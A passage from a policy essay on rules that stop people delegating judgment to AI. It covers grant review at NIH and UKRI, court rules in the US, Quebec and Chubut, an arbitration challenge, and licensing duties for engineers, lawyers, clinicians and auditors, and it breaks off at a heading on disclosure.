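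The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses LLMs to sort live proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that the lowest-scoring proposals go to human experts for quick reviews, and that La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if the LLM and two human reviewers all judge it weak. Times Higher Education reported on AI "triage" at CRANE, a UKRI-supported network. CRANE had no such check, and making the model perfectly secure would not have resolved its applicants' objections. UKRI's policy on generative AI sets duties for individual assessors but has no clause about funders that automate a stage of assessment themselves, and funders should write one.

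*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared the scores of six open-weight models with those of human reviewers on 2,267 recent applications to two of UKRI's research councils. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts. The average of those scores had a correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's scores, compared with 0.24 between two human reviewers.

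The model was a much poorer substitute for a panel member. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panellists, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf suggests that LLM scores could replace one human reviewer or help pick out the weakest proposals, but not replace the final panel. Gemma 3 27B is a fairly small model and no longer new, so current models may well do better. Agreement with reviewers who barely agree with each other is also a low standard, and it doesn't show that either the model or the reviewers can identify good research.

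### The case for a separate ban on delegation

Even if a secure model becomes as good as the average reviewer, funders will still have reason to restrict reviewers' use of it. A funder that wants a model's score can get it directly, and can choose the model, test it on past applications and decide how much weight to give its score. A reviewer who delegates the assessment to a model without saying so gives the funder the same kind of score labelled as an expert's opinion. If the funder also runs its own model, it may count nearly the same opinion twice and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

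The ban on delegation lets the funder know whose judgment it is counting. Unlike the need for confidentiality, this reason would still apply if security and models both improved.

Written reviews also matter more at NIH than they used to. Because the agency is short of meeting time, most panels will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications, down from about half, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The middle third can still be funded without discussion. For those applications, the panel has critiques from three assigned reviewers, but reviewers who can't explain their own critiques no longer run the risk of embarrassment when a colleague asks them to defend a point in a meeting.

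The main objection to a ban on delegation is that it is even harder to enforce than a ban on uploading, particularly when reviewers run a model on their own laptops. An agency can make enforcement somewhat easier by supplying a secure tool and forbidding all others, since it can then log what reviewers ask. It should also write the two bans as separate clauses, as the ERC did. Otherwise, approving a secure tool for uploads may accidentally permit delegation too.

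### Two NIH rules for applicants

NIH also has rules for applicants. In July 2025 it issued notice NOT-OD-25-132, which covers applications due on or after September 25, 2025. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that some principal investigators, the researchers who lead a project, had been submitting far more applications than the agency expected, possibly with the help of AI. Almeida's *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (2026) reports that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

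The University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* quotes the notice's two rules. NIH does not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it, and it accepts at most six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year.

The originality rule has serious problems. NIH allows AI help with "limited aspects" of an application, as it repeated in May 2026, but it is unclear how much help makes a section "substantially developed". Whatever the threshold, NIH has to find out how the applicant produced the text. Software that guesses from the wording whether an LLM wrote a text would wrongly flag some honest applicants. Even a perfect detector couldn't establish whether the ideas were original, since a researcher can have an original idea and let an LLM write it up, or take an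 idea from an LLM and write the text themselves.

If NIH detects the AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity to decide whether it was misconduct, according to the University of Rochester's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*.

The applicant's own account is the best evidence of AI use NIH could have, and in May it asked researchers to describe clearly how they had used AI in developing an application. But an applicant who admits to heavy use gives NIH a reason to refuse the application. UKRI avoids this problem by promising that disclosure will not affect the assessment, although it forbids applicants to generate whole sections without human involvement. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, published by the British charity Wellcome, requires applicants to declare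 AI use, with some exceptions.

NIH can enforce the cap by counting applications, without judging anyone's prose or honesty. Every application names its principal investigators, so NIH and the applicants will get the same number, and the false positive rate should be close to zero. The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. According to thesify, a company that makes academic writing software, NIH's March 2026 policy statement exempts training, research education and conference grants.

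The cap would have limited the investigator with 40 applications to six. It also gives every applicant a reason to submit only their best ideas. But it does not regulate AI use, because it applies equally to applications written by hand and by an LLM. It also burdens careful researchers, since resubmitting a revised proposal counts toward the limit. A large laboratory can get around the cap by naming different members as principal investigators.

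The cap also doesn't limit the total number of applications. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council round, and by September it had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, before the small business deadlines had passed. Fewer than 6,000 investigators could produce 35,000 applications by using their whole year's allowance in one round. These totals don't prove that the cap failed, because there might have been even more applications without it. AI may not be the main cause of the growth. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) attributes the pressure on British funders partly to AI and partly to tighter finances and fewer funding opportunities.

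Under one of its new measures, UKRI will use in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards. This comes closer to testing whether the ideas belong to the applicant, and UKRI's rules already forbid applicants from using generative AI in an interview. An applicant who let an LLM design the study might still prepare well enough to pass, but would at least have to understand the proposal.

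## Keeping the decision with the judge: courts and arbitration

Court systems have written rules on what judges may delegate to AI, even though nobody can question a judge about a verdict, because deliberations are secret and judges are independent. A funder, by contrast, can interview an applicant if it doubts that the ideas are the applicant's own. Most court rules allow more help than a conference or funder would, and reserve only the decision for the judge.

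### What judges may not hand over

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its courts on July 31, 2025. A spokesperson declined to release a copy, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, so outsiders know it mainly from a letter to the Senate by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The task force behind the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution if judges use AI on novel legal questions. It also says judges and staff should verify any AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The letter leaves open whether writing the reasons for a decision is also a core function.

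In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited fake cases. The province's courts then jointly adopted ten pages of guidelines, which Lee (2026) describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. The guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to help with administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons.

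The courts of Washington, D.C., adopted a looser policy in July 2025. Under it, users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool" (quoted in Murph, 2026, *Guardrails First*). A guide for support staff lists permissible uses, including legal research, document analysis and predictive analysis of case outcomes. A judge who sees such a prediction before ruling has received something very like a recommendation, though not a decision.

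New York State's interim policy of October 10, 2025 mostly regulates tools and data. *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (Wang, 2025) reports that judges and staff must take a training course and keep confidential or private information out of any generative AI program the court system doesn't manage, even if the document containing it is public. They may use only approved products, which include the free version of ChatGPT but not the paid one. Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas warned that AI "is not designed to replace human judgment", but this gives an investigator little to check. The limits on tools are more useful, since the court system manages several of the approved products itself.

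The highest court of Argentina's Chubut province, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, issued its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* in April 2025. Judges may ask AI for ideas or drafts, but they must anonymise the data they enter and review the output before using it. They may not delegate the decision.

The model policy described in California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), by contrast, covers court staff for any use of generative AI but judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. It would apply to a clerk who used a chatbot to tidy a memo but not to a judge who used one to decide a custody dispute. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid telling judges how to decide cases, but their policy omits the most important kind of delegation.

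Some of the most detailed guidelines are not binding. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), written by five judges and a professor, approves of using AI to summarise briefs and depositions, build timelines and check whether a party has misstated the law. ICML's permissive policy and the ERC both ban AI summaries. Courts can be less strict because the lawyers on each side know the record and can object if an order gets it wrong.

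Dixon and colleagues also object to delegation because a judge who takes information or analysis from an AI tool risks relying on something the parties have had no chance to rebut. A judge is supposed to decide on the material both sides have seen. The objection doesn't apply to peer review, where a reviewer may look up whatever seems relevant.

### Who could enforce these rules

| Rule | Status | Who could act on a breach by a judge |
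|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance | Advice | Nobody, on the strength of the guidance alone |
| New York State policy | Binding on judges and staff | The State Commission on Judicial Conduct |
| D.C. Courts policy | Internal policy in mandatory terms | The D.C. commission that disciplines judges |
| Quebec guidelines | Guidelines in mandatory terms | The councils that hear complaints about judges |
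| Chubut directives | Binding | Disciplinary bodies |
| California model policy | Template that courts need not adopt | Nobody, for AI use in deciding a case |
| Dixon and colleagues' guidelines | Advice | Nobody |

Staff are easier to control than judges. A judge can discipline a clerk, and Wang notes that New York's judges and supervisors may bar their staff from using particular products. The New York policy also applies to judges, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. But only the Commission on Judicial Conduct can publicly admonish or remove a judge, as the Queens Daily Eagle explains. Senator Hinchey's bill would give the commission a specific offence to investigate, and the senator plans to press for it in the 2027 session.

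Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge can dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. That rule is likely to hinder a litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote an order. The guidance has not led to common rules either. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "there are no standards right now."

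### What federal judges tell their staff

Without a common standard, the rule that applies is often the one a judge sets for their own chambers. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), forthcoming in the *Sedona Conference Journal*, reports a Northwestern University survey that asked judges about those rules. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied.

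Of those judges, 38.4 percent had never used an AI tool in their work. The most common uses were legal research, at 30.0 percent, and reviewing documents, at 15.5 percent. Out of 110 judges, only two said they used AI to make decisions, five to inform decisions, and two to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders.

The judges' policies for the people who work for them varied widely:

| Policy on AI use in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
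|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The remaining judges had no staff. If discouraging AI doesn't count as an official policy, the share without one rises to 41.7 percent.

These labels can be a poor guide to a chamber's actual rules. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI had a firm rule against using it to generate the content of orders, while another who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use the AI in Westlaw, a legal database, for research. The two chambers may have much the same rule in practice. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work just after reporting that they used at least one of the listed tools, so the figures for particular uses are probably too low.

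Judges also don't always know how their staff use AI. When asked, one wrote "I don't know", and another was not certain whether staff used it at all. One judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the research findings. A policy that covers only "those who work in chambers" would not apply to the spouse.

The sample is also small, so even if the judges who replied were typical, the share who had used AI in their work would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Only six appeals judges answered, and judges who felt uneasy about their own AI use had an obvious reason not to reply. The survey is good evidence that chambers differ and that many have no written rule, but much weaker evidence on how rarely judges delegate decisions.

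### The two withdrawn orders

Judge Neals and Judge Wingate each had a faulty order reach the public docket in the summer of 2025, even though Neals had a rule and Wingate had a review procedure.

Neals's June 30 opinion in a securities case involving the company CorMedix misstated case law, included fake quotations, and attributed to the defendants statements they had apparently never made. Wingate's July 20 order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain. The order also cited declarations from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

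On July 22, defence lawyers in the New Jersey case wrote to Neals about the mistakes. The same day, Mississippi's lawyers filed a motion asking Wingate to clarify the order issued two days earlier.

Both judges took their orders off the public docket and gave little explanation at the time. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning AI. Wingate's court substituted a corrected order that carried the original date. When the state asked for the first version to be put back on the record, the court refused and described the errors as "clerical".

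The judges disclosed the AI use only after Senator Grassley wrote to them on October 6. Neals (2025) replied that the intern had done legal research with ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Wingate replied that the clerk had used Perplexity to synthesise public information from the docket. Both judges said the drafts had skipped the usual review, which included citation checks. They said they had removed the orders so nobody, particularly people without a lawyer, would rely on them.

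There is good reason to doubt that the ordinary review would have caught the errors in Wingate's case, although the judges' explanation suggests it would have. His corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. Either the corrected order also went out without the review, or the review missed an invented case.

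Both judges then tightened their procedures. Grassley told the Senate that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem, and praised a New York federal judge who had begun requiring lawyers to declare their AI use.

The most serious consequence came on October 22, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the same law and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The majority cited "extraordinarily grave errors" in Wingate's orders and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Having a case reassigned is embarrassing for a judge, but a lawyer who filed the same invented material could have been fined and referred to the bar.

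The appeals court could easily examine the first order because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" the state had done so. Clerks keep withdrawn orders under their retention rules, but the public can't see them. Court rules should require a withdrawn order to stay on the docket, clearly marked as withdrawn. The mark would protect people without lawyers, and the evidence would remain available.

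In the speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley also pointed out that the parties in both cases had the money and legal talent to push back. He worried that if the same thing happened to someone poor or without a lawyer, the truth might never come out. The winning side has little reason to report an invented case that helped it win.

### Secret deliberation and public reasons

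Judges have to publish reasons, the losing party has a motive to attack them, and a higher court can overturn the result. But these checks apply to the reasons, and a judge who breaks a ban on delegation can still publish reasons that look sound. Two courts in Chubut disagreed about what to do in such a case.

On June 4, 2025, a judge in the town of Esquel sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defendant appealed on grounds such as the weakness of the evidence, and did not complain about AI. While reading the judgment, the appeal judges found a stray line just above section IV: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" (translated from Spanish). In that section, the trial judge had rejected the defence's challenges to the two main pieces of prosecution evidence, which were security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the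 images with the defendant.

The appeal court annulled the judgment on its own initiative in October 2025 and ordered a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía gave the reasons in Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). The trial judge had not recorded the use of AI, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could find out what the judge had asked for or trace the reasoning. The section named people involved in the trial, which suggested that the judge had not anonymised the data. The stray line showed that human review had failed. The judge had also probably delegated the decision on a constitutional objection. Estefanía admitted that the court would never have discovered the AI use without the line.

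On March 13, 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Chubut's procedural code allows a court to annul a judgment only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes the parties concrete harm. The highest court held that being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling does not prove either of these, or that a machine replaced the judge's deliberation. The AI directives bind judges, but breaking them does not void a judgment. The court sent the defendant's original appeal to a new panel, which must follow this interpretation.

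The highest court had a serious argument about independence. If the parties could demand to know which materials a judge consulted and discarded, they could challenge the judge's private thinking in every case. A judge who discusses a hard point with a colleague does not have to report the conversation, but must give the parties reasons they can test.

Reasons can be testable without being the judge's own. Estefanía pointed out that Chubut's code already forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to subordinate staff and makes the resulting acts invalid. It therefore matters legally who decided, even when the result is well argued. After the highest court's ruling, a party who suspects delegation to AI must prove that it happened, but the secrecy of deliberation makes almost all the evidence inaccessible. Disciplinary bodies can still punish a breach of the directives, but they too would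 need a judge to leave a line like this one in the text.

According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the defence in a Colombian criminal trial found a draft judgment in the digital case file before the trial ended. The draft already weighed the evidence and imposed 18 years in prison, and it showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court protected the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The defence could use the file to show that someone had written a conviction before closing arguments, which would have been just as improper if a clerk had written it by hand.

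Appeals therefore expose delegation only when it leaves a visible defect and someone has the means to challenge it. If models invent fewer cases, judges' orders will contain fewer of these defects. That is good for litigants, but it will make delegation even harder to detect on appeal.

### When the decision-maker is an arbitrator

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. Their awards are often confidential, and a US court can set one aside only on narrow grounds, such as the arbitrator exceeding their powers. Few rules cover arbitrators' use of AI. JAMS, a large US arbitration provider, has issued guidelines only for disputes that involve AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

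John LaPaglia tried to use the "exceeded powers" ground after losing an arbitration against the video game company Valve. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (LaPaglia, 2025), filed in a federal court in California in April 2025, asked the court to cancel the award, in part because the arbitrator had allegedly relied on AI to decide the case. The evidence, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), included uncited factual statements in the award that neither side had proved or even argued. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI wrote one paragraph. The response listed awkward phrasing and redundancy as signs of AI, though lawyers' own writing can have both.

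The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds. It did not decide whether delegation to AI would void an award.

Arbitration does have one advantage, which is that the parties can put the rules in their contract. They could require the arbitrator to decide personally and to cite the record for every finding of fact. The first duty would be as hard to check as it is in court. A breach of the second would be visible in the award, so a party in LaPaglia's position could point to it without relying on ChatGPT's output.

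## Making the licence holder answerable: law, medicine, engineering and audit

Long before LLMs existed, licensing bodies had to deal with people who signed judgments they had not made. An engineer, doctor, lawyer or auditor holds a licence that a regulator can take away, and a signature or seal ties that person to a particular piece of work. Regulators therefore mostly let professionals choose their tools but require whoever signs to have exercised the judgment. A few recent laws on health insurance and therapy go further and forbid particular uses of AI.

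### Sealing plans without supervising them

Engineering has the most developed rules of this kind. In the United States, a licensed engineer seals final drawings, reports and calculations. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or was in responsible charge of it, which means personally directing and controlling it. The *Model Rules* (2022), a template for state boards from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), forbid engineers to seal any other work.

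The Hawaii engineering board's *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources* (2025) defines the offence of plan stamping as sealing a document that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised. The Oklahoma Attorney General (2017) reviewed a typical older case, in which an engineer had sealed drawings without directly supervising the unlicensed person who made them. An engineer who seals an unsupervised AI design commits much the same offence, because the offence does not depend on who or what produced the drawings.

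An engineer must do more than carefully check the finished drawings. The National Society of Professional Engineers, in its position statement *Responsible Charge*, expects the engineer to take part from conception to completion. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the technical decisions in the design.

NCEES turns this idea into four conditions, which must all be "met and documented". The client must have made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must have supervised the work and contributed to it before it was complete, must have reviewed the final version, and must have made any changes it needed. An engineer who types a client's brief into an AI system, receives a complete design and checks it thoroughly would struggle to meet the second condition, because it is hard to call that supervision. An engineer who chose between alternatives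 and corrected the design as it developed has a much stronger case.

NCEES wrote another legitimate route for engineers who take over a colleague's unfinished work or adapt a standard design to a new site. The successor may keep the drafting but must perform all the professional services, including doing the calculations, researching building codes and compiling a complete design file, and has the burden of proving this. Hawaii similarly accepts work that the licensee has substantially redesigned or recalculated. This seems the right standard for a finished design from an AI system, although it would remove much of the time saved.

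### How boards prove a lack of supervision

Florida tests whether an engineer was in responsible charge by asking the engineer questions. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions*, engineers must be able to discuss their decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt about their proficiency and involvement. The questions can cover design criteria, methods of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of alternatives. Engineers have to show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, but they need not defend those decisions as they would in an adversarial proceeding.

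Editors and funders could use this test too, but it measures proficiency better than involvement. A good engineer could study a design produced by an AI system the night before and answer well. A board therefore also needs records made during the work.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks for such records in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Licensees who use AI should keep their calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs, and a record of how they validated the outputs, so that they can demonstrate responsible charge. They must also be able to reproduce the output without AI. That is a reasonable requirement for the load on a beam, but it is much harder to meet if the software compared thousands of layouts. A sensible board would presumably let the engineer verify the chosen layout by another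 method instead.

The guidelines are based on a binding rule about seals, which the board amended in May 2024. According to the board's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (2024), the new version no longer refers to employees and defines in more detail how a licensee exercises control. These changes make the rule easier to apply to work that no employee produced.

Boards punish inadequate supervision. *The North Carolina Bulletin* (2025), the board's newsletter, reports that in actions from December 2024 to November 2025, the board found that six engineers and one surveyor had sealed work they did not control or had not adequately supervised. Six of the seven received a reprimand, an ethics course and a penalty of between $2,000 and $5,000. The seventh, who had also violated a board order and failed to cooperate, lost their licence.

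The board also found the work deficient in only four of the seven cases. One engineer's sole listed violation was inadequate control, and the penalty was $2,500. An engineering board can therefore act on a failure of process even when it has found nothing wrong with the product. The highest court in Chubut refused to do this when a trial judge left a chatbot's stray line in a judgment.

Boards can do this partly because they can demand evidence. Hawaii's board can compel witnesses and documents, though a separate state office investigates complaints. In Oklahoma, a permit application for an apartment complex's bathing facility carried the seal of an engineer who had left the firm in 2023. The signature did not match the one on file, and the seal appeared to have been altered. The firm and its head ignored the board's questions and subpoenas, which counted as further violations. According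 to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026), the board proposed to fine each of them $20,000. The case involved forgery rather than delegation, but an engineer who used AI and refused to produce the project file would face the same difficulty. A conference has no comparable power to make a reviewer hand over their chat history.

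### How engineering boards treat AI

A one-sentence rule in the Florida Administrative Code, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. In the Canadian province of Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) similarly says that engineers' and geoscientists' existing obligations still apply when they use AI.

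NCEES adopted a position on AI at its August 2025 annual meeting (*Licensure Exchange*, 2025). NCEES wants licensees to check AI output independently before using it, to document their methods, data and assumptions, and not to use AI to work outside their competence. The position does not bind anyone by itself. When the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026, the board noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. An Idaho engineer who skips the recommended documentation may therefore have broken no rule, but is still prohibited from sealing work done outside their responsible charge.

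In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under professional oversight, rather than whether the licensee used it at all. Under ICML's conservative policy, the question was whether AI had been used, which a planted phrase could reveal. Cornett's question is fairer to engineers who use AI well, but answering it takes an expert with access to the whole project file.

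### Lawyers and unverified output

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains that the opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision, to generative AI. Lawyers may breach the duty of competence if they rely on AI output without the checking that the tool and task require. They must not leave work that calls for professional judgment to the tool alone. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers must follow their own state's rules.

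California may soon have stricter wording. In March 2026, at the request of the state's Supreme Court, a State Bar committee proposed changes to six conduct rules. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes the most important change, under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. The proposals are open for comment until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page.

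Even if California adopts this sentence, it would not itself be a basis for discipline, because it would be in a comment to the competence rule, and California's comments only help to interpret the rules. The competence rule itself covers lawyers who fail to act competently intentionally, recklessly, repeatedly or through gross negligence, so a lawyer who once forgot to check a harmless paragraph would probably not have broken it.

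The duty to verify "any output" is also hard to apply to agentic AI, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. A lawyer could check the final memo but not every search and discarded draft behind it. The Supreme Court had asked the State Bar to consider such systems, and Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objects that the proposed rules never mention them. The State Bar's *Agenda Item 6.3* describes new practical guidance that does address them.

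Invented citations are still the usual evidence against lawyers who misuse AI. In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The lawyer had written the drafts personally, then used ChatGPT to improve the writing and filed the result without reading it. A rule that allowed AI only for polishing would have permitted that use. The lawyer's failure was signing the brief without reading it, which the court could prove only because the errors were so obvious.

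### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Doctors mostly face the same general duty as engineers. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. Some states have gone further for health insurers, whose reviewers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether the insurer will pay.

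California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Software can apparently still approve requests, which is sensible because the harm to patients comes from wrongful denials.

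The statute regulates the insurer and lets state regulators inspect the tool. A system that sends out denials with no clinician involved would be easy to identify. A breach is harder to prove if a doctor clicks "deny" on every case the software has marked for denial. The doctor has then formally made the decision without considering the patient. The insurer's records would look much the same as if the doctor had read each file and agreed, unless they show how long each file was open.

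Other states have set different limits. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination even "partly". Taken literally, that could apply to a doctor who gave some weight to a software recommendation. An Arizona law, passed in 2025 and effective from 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording is better because it also covers a medical director who signs whatever a nurse or an outside contractor suggests.

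In August 2025, Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The ban on therapeutic communication is the easiest part to enforce, because the client was there and may have the messages. With a treatment plan, an investigator must determine whether the therapist who approved it had really reviewed it.

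### The audit file

Auditors must document their work as they do it. Under the US standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, the file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Audit firms keep the file for seven years. British standards use a similar test.

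The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in June 2025. The guidance adds no new requirements, but it works through a hypothetical tool that helps auditors select accounting entries for testing, and it explains what auditors should document. An auditor who cannot explain why the tool passed over certain entries may lack the evidence needed to support the signed opinion, even if the accounts are correct.

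The FRC inspects a sample of audit files every year without waiting for a complaint, and an inadequate file is itself a breach. This makes the duty to document stronger than one that matters only after something has gone wrong. But a file can show who reviewed a test without showing how carefully they reviewed it. Alongside its guidance, the FRC reported that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

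The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Forbidden act | Likely evidence | Who investigates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina engineering rules | Sealing work the engineer did not control | Project file, answers to questions | The state engineering board | $5,000 penalty; loss of licence |
| Hawaii engineering rules | Plan stamping | Project file, witnesses | A state complaints office | $1,000 per violation, with each day counted separately; loss of licence |
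| California lawyers' conduct rules | Incompetent work, including reckless reliance on AI | Invented citations, drafts | The State Bar | Disbarment |
| California SB 1120 | Letting AI deny, delay or modify care | Insurer's logs, clinicians' notes | State insurance and health plan regulators | Administrative penalties; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| Illinois therapy law | Letting AI treat clients or make therapeutic decisions | Messages, clients' testimony | The state licensing department | $10,000 per violation |
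| UK audit standards | Signing an opinion without adequate evidence | Audit file | The FRC, for major companies | Unlimited fine; exclusion from audit work |

### Few disciplinary cases so far

Licensing bodies have published very few decisions about professional judgment delegated to AI. None of the North Carolina summaries mentions AI. The clearest cases involve lawyers, such as Stephen Aarons in New Mexico. In those cases, a court usually found the fault and imposed the first penalty, and any referral to the disciplinary authorities comes later.

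The lack of cases is weak evidence that professionals are obeying the rules. Disciplinary proceedings are slow. Judging by the case numbers, North Carolina's board appears to have opened all seven of its supervision cases in 2023 or 2024, so many breaches from 2025 would not have reached a decision yet. A board can also punish an engineer for sealing unsupervised work without mentioning AI, so some AI cases may be hidden among the ordinary ones. Other breaches may go unreported because few people complain about a design that works.

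### Does liability make the signer check?

A signature is good evidence of who is responsible. Under the NCEES rules, a digital signature must be unique to the engineer, under the engineer's sole control, and invalid if anyone later alters the document. North Carolina's board nevertheless reports a rise in the fraudulent use of seals. Even a genuine signature takes only a second to add, and it doesn't show whether the engineer spent a week on the design or never opened it.

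Licensing bodies would reply that they don't need to observe the thinking. An engineer who may have to pay damages, or lose a career, has a strong reason to check the work and knows better than any regulator which parts need checking. This is a good argument, and it explains why engineers could adopt calculators and design software without a new rule for each one. Relying on liability also avoids punishing careful people for using a forbidden tool.

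The argument weakens as AI systems improve. Suppose a proper check takes $1,000 of an engineer's time and would catch any serious error, while an undetected one would cost the engineer $200,000. If one AI design in 50 contains such an error, signing without checking costs the engineer $4,000 on average, so the check is worth it. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, the average cost is $200, and a selfish engineer stops checking. A licensing body could raise the penalties, but it would have to raise them again with every better model.

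A check can be worth doing even when the engineer has no financial reason to do it, because engineers don't pay for all the harm they cause. A collapsed building can cost far more than an engineer or an insurer can pay, and a defect may surface only after the engineer has retired. Liability also does nothing to preserve independent judgment, since a hundred engineers who sign designs from the same model may all pass the same rare mistake.

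The professions that rely on signatures most successfully also require a record of the work. Engineers need a documented part in the design, and auditors need a file that a stranger can follow. Peer review would have to add both the record and the liability. A reviewer has no licence to lose, and authors can rarely show that a lazy review harmed them. Florida's questions would be the easiest of the licensing bodies' tools to borrow. An editor who doubts a review could ask the reviewer which part of the proof they found weakest and why, without knowing whether the reviewer had used an LLM.

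## Writing a disclosure duty that can be checked

Declaring AI use takes a reviewer less effort than answering an editor's questions about a proof, and a disclosure rule spares the institution from deciding which uses to ban. But if someone uses an LLM without disclosing it, usually nobody else knows. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* by Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), a machine learning lecturer says that disclosure depends purely on authors' willingness, "because there is no proof in any sense".

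### How often people disclose

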